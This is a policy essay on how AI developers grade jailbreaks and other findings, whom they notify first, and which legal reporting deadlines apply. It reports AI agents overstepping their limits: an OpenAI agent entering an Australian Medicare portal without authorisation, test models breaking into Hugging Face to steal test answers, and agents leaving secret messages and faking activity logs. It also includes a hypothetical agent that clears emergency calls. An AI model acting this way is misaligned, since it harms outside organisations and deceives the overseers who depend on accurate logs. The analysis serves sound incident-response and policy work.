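If five companies release equally capable models with equally poor safeguards, an attacker who jailbreaks one model gains nothing that the other four could not provide. Each company could therefore grade its own jailbreak CJS-0, even though together they have made a dangerous ability available to everyone. Somebody has to assess the whole market as well as the individual findings. CNAS recommends monthly meetings at which CAISI, the National Security Agency and the developers would assess whether attackers or defenders are ahead.

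### The four axes from CNAS

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS published its own proposal for grading jailbreaks. The proposal has four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion.

"Unlocks" refers to how dangerous the unlocked content is and whether people could already get it elsewhere, so it closely resembles Anthropic's capability gain. Universality resembles breadth but extends across fields, and a jailbreak that worked for both hacking and chemical weapons would rank highest. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, from one sophisticated team to anyone who can copy a published prompt. It covers discoverability and some of what Anthropic calls ease of weaponisation.

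Depth, which has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft, is whether a jailbreak works only for a single exchange, throughout a longer conversation, or during an extended task that the model carries out on its own. Serious cyberattacks usually take many steps, so a jailbreak that lasts longer is more dangerous. In tests described in Fable 5's documentation, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. A grade based only on the first version would soon have been too low.

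CNAS differs mainly in wanting the government to grade the finding and match its response to the grade. It also proposes no numerical scores. The responses range from a repair by the developer to limiting access to users with a verified identity and, at the extreme, cutting off public access.

### What an agreed scale would have changed

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding scores zero for capability gain and is therefore CJS-0. With an agreed scale, an official who disagreed would have had to name something the jailbroken Fable 5 could do that the other models could not. Engineers can test such a claim quickly, and Anthropic had already compared the reported abilities with GPT-5.5's by the time it published its statement on 12 June. Jassy and the other callers could also have given officials a provisional grade with reasons, which would have been easier to check than a general warning.

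The government might still have acted the same way. It had threatened Anthropic with export controls some weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation it linked to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos, according to the White House account in Axios. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out, according to *Washington Post* reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite. Officials also reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think no developer can build these, and under that standard even a CJS-1 jailbreak counts as a failure.

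A scale would have helped most if the government and the company had agreed beforehand how to respond to each level, for example that no one would recall a model over a CJS-1 finding. Anthropic's draft defines the levels but doesn't specify how the government would respond to them.

### Who does the grading

A company whose safeguards have failed has an interest in calling the failure minor. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), who have both reported jailbreaks to developers, describe companies that grade findings by unpublished criteria and dispute outsiders' assessments. The criteria differ so much that one developer may give little weight to a finding that another puts in its top class. Confidentiality terms often prevent the researcher from contesting the grade in public.

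They support the CJS scale and want every developer to publish criteria that an outside expert could apply. Ideally, researchers could appeal to an independent expert. If the developer overruled that expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision and count it in published statistics, so that habitual undergrading would damage the developer's reputation.

So far, AI companies are mostly building these grading systems themselves. In November the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a rating system based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group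 Takes Shape*. By contrast, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have federal agencies define hazard levels for AI, much as they already do for nuclear facilities.

A single score would still have weaknesses even if it were graded independently. Anthropic's draft borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns that CVSS scores don't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected computer is used for. The US cybersecurity agency has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on these scores. The four CJS criteria similarly don't account for where a jailbreak works, though the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot.

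### Findings without an attacker

The CJS scale covers only cyberattacks. Its criteria might also suit biological weapons, but graders would need longer, because nobody can quickly and safely check whether the instructions work. The danger would also last longer, because administrators can patch a software flaw but a recipe for a pathogen stays useful.

The scale does not work for behaviour faults at all. The flattering version of GPT-4o did not help attackers, so it would score zero for capability gain and count as CJS-0, however many people it misled. The danger of such a fault depends largely on how many people it reaches. In the earlier example, the share of conversations that encourage people to stop taking prescribed drugs rose by 0.4 percentage points. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would mean 400,000 more such conversations daily. If one in a thousand of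 those users gave up a medicine they needed, 400 more people would be at risk every day. The developer can measure the increase in these conversations but has to guess how many users give up a medicine they need.

Anthropic uses words such as "low" to rate the general risk of agents acting outside their task. In August 2026 it raised the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell how large that step is or compare it with another company's rating. The closest thing to a shared scale is the AI Vulnerability Scoring System from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. It covers agent misalignment but has only reached version 0.8, according to Resilient Cyber, whose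 author is a founding member of the scoring project.

Until a better scale exists, a developer could grade an agent's conduct by four facts that staff can establish quickly: which systems it entered, whether it had permission, whether it hid what it did, and whether anyone can undo the damage. Once OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face break-in to models it was testing with weakened refusals, it knew they had entered another company's systems without permission. That was enough to justify the highest grade, whatever the models' reasons were.

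## Choosing whom to tell first

After grading a finding, a developer has to decide whom to tell first outside the company. A reasonable rule is to start with whoever can reduce the harm soonest, and to tell few enough people to prevent leaks. Any report the law requires should go out at the same time. The developer of a hosted model can often do more than any outsider by repairing the model, but it can notify outsiders while its engineers work on the repair.

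A recipient can reduce the harm only if they notice the message, believe it and have the power to act on it. Technicians are therefore often better to tell first than their superiors. For example, a hospital's own staff can change its passwords in an afternoon, but a health minister cannot.

Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Suppose each organisation told about a jailbreak has a 2% chance of leaking it before the repair is ready. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10% with five organisations and about 64% with fifty (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Telling one more organisation makes sense if the harm it could prevent in the meantime exceeds the added chance of a leak multiplied by the harm a leak would cause. Developers can seldom put figures on this, but they can work out what each proposed recipient would do before the repair is ready, and can delay telling those who could only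 wait.

With a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, the users themselves can act soonest, so the rule leads directly to publication.

Developers send legally required reports at the same time as other warnings, because the authority named in the statute may be unable to do anything about the harm that week. Waiting for the authority's reply before warning a victim delays the warning without any benefit.

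### An order for each kind of finding

The table applies the rule to the six kinds of finding, assuming that the developer is already fixing what it can. The gap between telling one recipient and telling the next may be hours or weeks, depending on the grade.

| Finding | First | Second | Third | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour fault in a product | Users and business customers together | Authorities in the affected field, such as health | Other developers | Users can stop relying on the model at once, and attackers gain little |
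| Way past a safeguard | Other developers whose models have the same weakness, and companies that host the model | A government testing body such as CAISI | The public, without the prompt | Only those who run the models can repair them |
| Dangerous ability nobody tested for | Specialists who can blunt it, such as software maintainers or health-security agencies | Developers of similar models | The public, in general terms | Defences can take months to build |
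| Misuse in progress | The intended victims | Police or the national cybersecurity agency | Other developers | Victims can protect themselves within hours, and culprits who lose one model can try another |
| Harm to an outsider | The affected organisation's security team | The cybersecurity agency of that organisation's country, on the same day | The maker of any software the model exploited | The victim has to close the hole and search its records |
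| Error in an earlier safety claim | Anyone about to make a decision that depends on the claim | Outside evaluators who relied on it | The public, soon afterwards | The people relying on the claim can still change course |

Misuse in progress is the hardest case. Police who are close to identifying a gang may ask the developer to keep quiet for a few days. That is reasonable if the gang is still preparing a fraud, but not if it is already inside a hospital's computers.

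Who should hear first about a dangerous ability depends on the field. If a model turns out to be good at finding flaws in a widely used program, the program's maintainers can start repairing them. Biosecurity specialists can watch for suspicious DNA orders or prepare treatments, but this takes much longer than repairing software, so they need to hear earlier and the public needs to wait longer for details.

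A developer that finds a jailbreak should tell other developers before governments, because the other developers can fix it. If the jailbreak is severe, governments should hear very soon afterward, as happened in the Fable 5 case, where Amazon told officials soon after it told Anthropic.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the online portal where Services Australia publishes figures on health spending and drug subsidies. Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal, lacked the usual safeguards, and ran an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The breach was therefore not a post-release finding, but OpenAI still had to decide whom to tell.

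Gibson (2026) reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* that OpenAI had asked the agent to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent was supposed to use published statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then discovered that it could make the Medicare server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface, without an account or password, and it retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

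The break-in happened around 4 or 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, and the public learned of it 97 days later. Some accounts date the break-in to 18 June, probably because it was still that day in the United States.

| Part of the delay | Dates in 2026 | Days | Would a better choice of recipient have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August | 54 | No |
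| From the record to the email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 | No, but a willingness to send incomplete information would have |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 | Yes, by most of it |
| From the prime minister's office to public news | 19 to 24 September | 5 | Perhaps by a few days |

For most of the first 54 days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It found the breach while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face intrusion in July. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, possibly some days earlier, so the second part of the delay may be slightly longer than 29 days.

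OpenAI spent those 29 days investigating. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Kwon now thinks it is "better to inform even with partial information". OpenAI also apparently had no settled procedure for reporting such incidents. Three days before the email, Fortune (2026) reported that the company was still developing a framework for doing so.

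The notice was inaccurate despite the extra time. The email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, meaning passwords or keys. But OpenAI's account of the breach, released at the end of September and quoted by Gibson, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The victim needs this information to know which passwords to change. A two-line warning in mid-August, marked as provisional, would have been more useful than a polished but inaccurate email a month later. Drug regulators likewise accept incomplete first reports of deaths in clinical trials.

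The choice of recipient mattered most in the days after the email. OpenAI wrote to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The email arrived at 2:42 am on a Thursday, and the security team found it at 2:12 pm on the Friday. The team treated it as a tip about a possible flaw, although the email had made clear that a model had already used the flaw to get in. After the weekend, the team began checking whether the flaw was real, and it confirmed this on Tuesday 15 September. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity and signals intelligence agency, the same day. The email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

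OpenAI wrote to the kind of inbox that organisations set up so that researchers can report flaws. That would have been the right address for a researcher who had only noticed the hole, but OpenAI was reporting a break-in by its own model. A call to Services Australia's 24-hour security operations centre, with a copy of the report to the Signals Directorate, could have reached people able to act within hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, earlier in September, but by Marles's account Altman did not mention the breach. A minister would have been a poor first recipient because he could not have closed the hole himself, but he could have made sure that somebody read the email.

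Fortune's *Expressed my disappointment* (2026) reports that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two days later and called both the delay and the manner of the notification unacceptable. If technical staff on both sides had talked sooner, the announcement would probably have come sooner too.

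Telling a better recipient first could thus have saved perhaps ten of the 97 days, and sending an earlier, rougher notice could have saved up to 29 more. The delay seems to have done little damage, since Marles described the information as "not particularly sensitive". But until Services Australia dealt with the hole, anyone else could have found and used it, and Kwon agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email.

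OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It is still searching around 50 petabytes of data for more incidents, at a cost of over $500,000 a day. A developer with so many victims to notify also has to decide which to tell first. It should start with those whose systems are still vulnerable and whose data are most sensitive, even if it finished investigating other cases earlier.

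### What AI companies tell one another

Services Australia needed OpenAI's email to repair its own system. Other messages about AI risks serve different purposes, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that people who confuse these purposes design channels that serve none of them well.

Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange in which developers, researchers and governments all contribute and learn. For example, one company might show the others a new jailbreak technique before criminals adopt it. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after an event that meets a set definition. The law usually requires it, and information mostly flows one way. Incident response is the urgent work of containing the damage and recovering from it. The developer's staff generally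 lead this work, with outside help where necessary.

The email to Services Australia was part of incident response, but it went through a channel built for unsolicited tips. A well-run incident reporting system would have informed the government sooner, but it might not have closed the hole, because an authority that receives reports may have no staff to act on them. The Forum itself makes this point, and it also warns that companies will share less if sharing a finding with competitors can trigger a legal duty to report it.

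The brief's position on deadlines is more debatable. It recommends timelines that allow "thorough analysis", because a deadline that leaves no time to find the cause will produce unreliable reports. That is true of a full report, but the Medicare case shows the risk of a company holding its first warning to the same standard. A short deadline for a provisional notice and a longer one for the explanation would meet both concerns.

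The Forum's member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about risks from the most advanced models. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are taking part. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data; threats to models, such as attempts to steal or manipulate them; and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons. Recipients may use what they learn only for specified safety and security purposes, such as improving their safeguards or testing their own models.

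This list plainly doesn't cover a flattering chatbot, but it is less clear whether it covers an agent that breaks into a government website. The agreement's "threats" are attacks on AI models, while the Medicare breach was an attack by an AI model, though the breach might count as evidence of a dangerous ability. It is not public whether OpenAI used the channel in August to suggest that the other members search their own logs.

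Little else about how the channel works in practice is public. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The May brief adds that this has led to concrete improvements at member firms. Neither document gives the number of findings shared, how soon after discovery companies shared them, or whether all six members contributed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the channel carries several warnings a week or several a year. The Forum could publish these numbers without revealing any jailbreaks.

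The Forum's membership is also narrow. It plans to try sharing information with other leading AI companies and to explore sharing it with governments, but for now a developer that finds a jailbreak affecting a Chinese open-weight model has to contact that model's developer on its own.

### Telling defenders first

The Forum's agreement connects companies that build models, but not the hospitals, water companies and software maintainers that would have to withstand an attack. Joe O'Brien and colleagues proposed a way to reach these defenders in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). A dual-use capability, such as finding flaws in software, can be used to help or to harm.

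The scheme adapts the way security researchers report software flaws. Someone who finds evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, such as a developer or an outside tester, reports it to a coordinator. The coordinator assesses the reports and passes the important ones to defenders, meaning the agencies and companies able to analyse and respond to the danger. Reporting could be voluntary, compulsory or a mixture. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the ability spreads.

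Suppose a developer learns after release that its model can find flaws in the control software of water pumps. The developer may not know who makes such software or which water companies use it. A coordinator could find out, ask an agency to reproduce the result, and send the manufacturers the details they need to write a patch. It might at first give the water companies only advice to disconnect certain controllers from the internet. This would let the much larger group of water companies take precautions while keeping the dangerous details within a small group.

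A coordinator has drawbacks too. It adds a step, which could take days if the office is understaffed, and it collects the most dangerous findings in one place, which makes it a target for thieves. A developer that already knows whom to warn, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case, should therefore call the victim directly and inform the coordinator at the same time.

Since 2024, companies and governments have built parts of this system. The Forum's agreement covers exchanges between developers. CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain can test whether a reported ability is real. Anthropic gave its partners access to Claude Mythos 5. Access to the model is more useful to defenders than a warning, but it helps only those the company selects.

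There still seems to have been no central coordinator in June 2026, since word of the Amazon jailbreak reached Washington through telephone calls. The officials who took the calls had no established way to assess the danger and warn likely targets, and a more serious finding might have reached them the same way.

### Favoured customers, spies and foreign governments

Private notice gives some people valuable information before others. In 2017 researchers told Intel about Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in processor designs that could let one program read another's secrets. Intel worked on fixes for about six months with a small group of large technology companies. When the flaws became public in January 2018, smaller cloud companies that had not been told about them had to rush to protect their customers. One of them, Joyent, complained that its rivals had a six-month head start.

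The same could easily happen in AI, where a developer's largest customers are often also its investors or competitors. But the alternative is to tell everyone at once, including attackers. A developer can reduce the unfairness by writing down beforehand who qualifies for early notice, based on how exposed they are and what they can repair, not how much they spend. It could also publish the list of recipients and the dates once the embargo ends. The Forum's limits on use are sensible for the same reason, although outsiders cannot check whether members obey them.

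Telling a government first raises a different worry, because some agencies that defend computers also break into them. The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and used it for espionage. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. A month later, the WannaCry attack used that tool to disable computers around the world, including many in English hospitals. An agency that learned of a new jailbreak or an unpatched flaw from an AI developer could also be tempted to keep it secret and use it.

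A developer should tell the owner of a flawed system before it tells an intelligence agency, or at least at the same time, because a flaw loses most of its value to a spy once the owner has repaired it. In the Medicare case, that would have meant telling Services Australia before the Signals Directorate. This order doesn't help with abilities that nobody can patch, or with jailbreaks of open-weight models. In those cases, the developer has to decide whether the agency is more likely to help defend the public than to exploit what it learns, and can prefer a civilian testing body where one exists.

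Companies may also fear that a government will use their own notice against them. Albanese's announcement came with an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges over a breach that Australia might not have discovered on its own. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties, but a company abroad could still conclude that silence is safer. The government's review recommended exploring protections for developers that promptly report incidents and near misses. The model would be Australia's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what officials may do with information that a company volunteers about a cyberattack. The review also recommended considering compulsory reporting with deadlines and a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. These proposals are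 compatible if the law punishes carelessness and late reporting but ensures that prompt reporting never makes a company's position worse. Protecting companies that report would not stop spying, however, because a rule about prosecutions would not restrict an intelligence agency's other work.

Finally, giving some parties early notice could mean that foreign governments hear last. The Forum's current members are all American companies or parts of them, and O'Brien and colleagues designed their scheme around US agencies. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability may tell the US government in June and everyone else in September, while people in Nairobi and Jakarta keep using the same model. American officials could also forbid the company to tell anyone abroad. The order that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 shows how far they may go.

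Nationality is a poor guide to who can reduce the harm. Intel told Chinese customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba, about the processor flaws before it told the US government, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. This reasonably alarmed American officials, because Chinese intelligence might have learned of the flaws through those companies. But it also let makers of widely used computers prepare repairs. The choice is much easier when the harm is to a particular organisation, because the victim and its own government need the details and other governments generally do not. Most countries have a national team for computer emergencies, and a developer can collect these teams' telephone numbers in advance.

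## Meeting the legal reporting deadlines

For the worst incidents, the law sets who must be told and by when. A single accident can require a large AI developer to report to half a dozen authorities on two continents. But if the developer discovers that its model can help build a weapon, and nobody has built one, it may not have to report the discovery to anyone.

Three American states have passed laws on incidents at leading AI developers. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, compares these laws with the EU's rules. The table also includes older or more general laws on personal data, software security and listed companies, which also apply to AI companies.

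| Rule | Trigger | Clock starts | Deadline | Recipient | Does the public see the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since 1 January 2026 | A critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | No, only anonymised yearly totals, starting in 2027 |
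| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 hours as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services; in 24-hour cases, as in California | No, only anonymised yearly totals, starting in 2028 |
| Illinois' SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | The same | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 hours as in California | The emergency management agency and the attorney general; in 24-hour cases, as in California | No, only anonymised yearly totals, starting in 2029 |
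| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73; in practice from 2 December 2027 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | Awareness of the incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The national market surveillance authority | No |
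| GDPR, since 2018 | A personal data breach that puts people at risk | Awareness | 72 hours | The data protection authority | No, but the people affected must hear if the risk to them is high |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting rules since 11 September 2026 | An actively exploited flaw or a severe security incident in a product | Awareness | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | A national computer emergency team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | No, but affected users must hear |
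| US securities rules, since December 2023 | A cyber incident that is material to investors | The company's decision that it is material | Four business days | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Yes |

### The state laws

All three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident. In the text of the California statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, it covers four events:

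- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

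A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

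The laws apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The report can be very short. California requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Its 15-day deadline is generous for that. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, set a limit of 72 hours, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts how the bill's successor extended the limit to 15 days. New York and Illinois have since set 72-hour limits.

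New York and Illinois also start the reporting period earlier. A California developer could argue that it has not "discovered" a critical safety incident until its investigation ends. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours run from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred "or" learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. The second test would be pointless if companies could choose the later date, though some might read the wording that way. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, so it comes closest to the drug regulators' rule that a suspicion is enough.

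California can fine a developer up to $1 million for failing to report, but only if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Illinois can seek up to $3 million for repeat violations.

No federal statute requires AI developers to report such incidents. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers to give the Energy Department information about their models on request, but it sets no deadline for reporting incidents. An executive order of June 2026 provides for a vulnerability clearinghouse, a central point that collects reports of flaws and passes them to people who can fix them. The clearinghouse could suit flaws that have not yet hurt anyone. But an executive order directs federal agencies and can't by itself impose a new reporting duty on private companies.

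A message to the clearinghouse would not automatically replace a state filing either. California may accept compliance with a federal standard instead of its own, but only if the federal standard is at least as strict and the Office of Emergency Services has formally designated it. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* warns that the federal government may challenge or override some of the state laws.

### The EU AI Act

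Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which normally means those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Their developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets the deadlines in days. The code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Companies that decline to sign, such as Meta, must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

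Under the Code, a signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights. It has 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, to property or to the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights. The deadline for a breach is shorter than for a death presumably because an intruder may still have access to the developer's systems.

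A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, which might tempt a company not to look for it. The Code partly prevents this by requiring signatories to review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases.

The first report must include the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, and the developer's response and recommendations. The developer notes anything it does not yet know. It can send the root cause analysis later, so it does not have to explain the incident within five days. This is a good answer to the Frontier Model Forum's worry that short deadlines produce unreliable reports. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of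 resolving the incident. There is no deadline for resolving it, so a difficult case could require updates for years.

The Commission has also published a reporting template. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that the template has no field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final, which is odd given the reporting schedule. The Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

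Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or dispatches ambulances. The company that sells the system reports to a national authority, even if another company made the underlying model. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendment postponed Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts, the sections apply from 2 August 2028. These sections contain the test for whether a system is high-risk. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it has practically nothing to cover until the test applies.

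### Privacy, software and securities law

Under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, a company must report a breach of personal data within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, the company must also tell them directly. A model that reveals one user's conversations to another could easily trigger this rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches.

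American states have similar laws. Since January 2026, California has required companies to tell residents within 30 days of discovering a breach that exposed their data.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices sold in the EU. A manufacturer that becomes aware of a flaw attackers are already exploiting, or of a severe incident affecting the product's security, must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. An AI program that customers install is probably covered, and so are the remote services it depends on, but a chatbot available only through a website may not be. Whether a jailbreak counts as a "vulnerability" under the Act is also debatable. The case for counting it is strong if an attacker uses the jailbreak to steal data through an installed program, but not if a user gets the same program to write an offensive poem.

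Companies listed in the United States, such as Microsoft and Alphabet, must publicly disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. They must decide without unreasonable delay, but the deadline still depends on their own decision, a weakness it shares with the three-day deadline in European drug safety. The rule also concerns incidents on the company's own systems, so a company may have nothing to file if a criminal uses its model to rob somebody else.

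### One accident on every clock

Suppose a developer based in California and listed in New York sells an AI agent as a program that customers install. An Austrian firm has built the agent into a tool for dispatching ambulances. On Saturday 4 March 2028, while trying to speed up a slow search, the agent uses a flaw in the developer's program to get into the developer's customer database. It copies the login details of 40,000 Europeans and clears the queue of emergency calls to free memory. Dispatchers restore the queue within an hour, but one ambulance arrives late and a patient suffers lasting brain damage.

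At 9 am on Monday 6 March, the Austrian firm and the developer look at the logs together and see what the agent did. The developer disables the agent everywhere within the hour.

| Due in 2028 | Report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 March, 9 am | Early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act | Computer emergency team and ENISA |
| Thursday 9 March, 9 am | Fuller notice under the same Act | The same |
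| Thursday 9 March, 9 am | Data breach notice under the GDPR | Data protection authority |
| Thursday 9 March, 9 am | Critical safety incident reports | New York and Illinois |
| Saturday 11 March | Initial report under the Code of Practice | AI Office |
| Thursday 16 March | Securities filing, if the board decides on Friday 10 March that the theft of the logins is material | SEC and the public |
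| Tuesday 21 March | Critical safety incident report | California |
| Tuesday 21 March | Article 73 report, which the Austrian firm files | Austrian market surveillance authority |
| Saturday 8 April | First four-week update, if the initial report went in on 11 March | AI Office |
| Sunday 9 April | Final report under the Cyber Resilience Act, one month after the fuller notice | Computer emergency team and ENISA |
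| Monday 19 June | Final report under the Code, if the developer resolves the incident on 20 April | AI Office |

Several of these dates depend on a judgement. The state reports are due only if the agent's behaviour counts as a "loss of control", which California's statute does not define. The Code's two-day deadline, Wednesday 8 March, would have applied if the disruption had been irreversible, but the dispatchers recovered the queue. The states' 24-hour rule would have applied if the agent had still been running at other ambulance services and endangering patients, but the developer disabled it.

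Once New York's law takes effect, California's 15-day deadline will matter little to a developer covered by both laws, since the New York report will already contain everything California requires. The sensible course is to write one factual notice on the first day, including what is still unknown, and adapt it for each authority. New York and California both let companies amend a report, and the GDPR lets them supply information in stages.

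In this example the general public first learns of the accident on 16 March, ten days after the developer did, and only because the company has shareholders. The securities filing would probably focus on the stolen logins and their cost. The company does not have to explain publicly why the agent deleted emergency calls.

### Findings that trigger no deadline

The accident triggered so many reporting deadlines because a patient was hurt and customers lost data. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was a real cyberattack, but it injured nobody. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies the state definition to the break-in and finds that three of the four events it covers require actual harm on a scale the break-in did not reach. The fourth is deception of the developer. OpenAI's models had got around restrictions to steal the answers to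 a test, which might count as deception or just as using every available means. The test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest requirement to meet was a materially higher catastrophic risk, because the incident caused little financial damage and was far from a mass disaster.

METR later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. This evidence would strengthen the case for deception. But Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services had testified before METR published its findings, telling the state assembly's privacy committee on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen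 SB 53 after the hack*).

The European Code fits the break-in much better, because it requires cyberattacks to be reported within five days, even if nobody is injured. Its definition of a "model" includes versions with few or no safeguards, so it covers the models OpenAI was testing with safeguards turned off. One of the two models was already on the market. OpenAI therefore probably owed the AI Office a report, although the office could not enforce the rules until 2 August.

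Other findings fall outside both systems. If a developer finds a universal jailbreak that no criminal has used, or discovers six months after release that its model can design pathogens, the finding is not a critical safety incident in California or a serious incident in Europe. The invented company whose malware filter failed on 3 March would have had nothing to report unless someone did serious damage with the malware. Anthropic probably had no duty to report the gap in its biological-weapons classifiers either, since the gap had no known victim.

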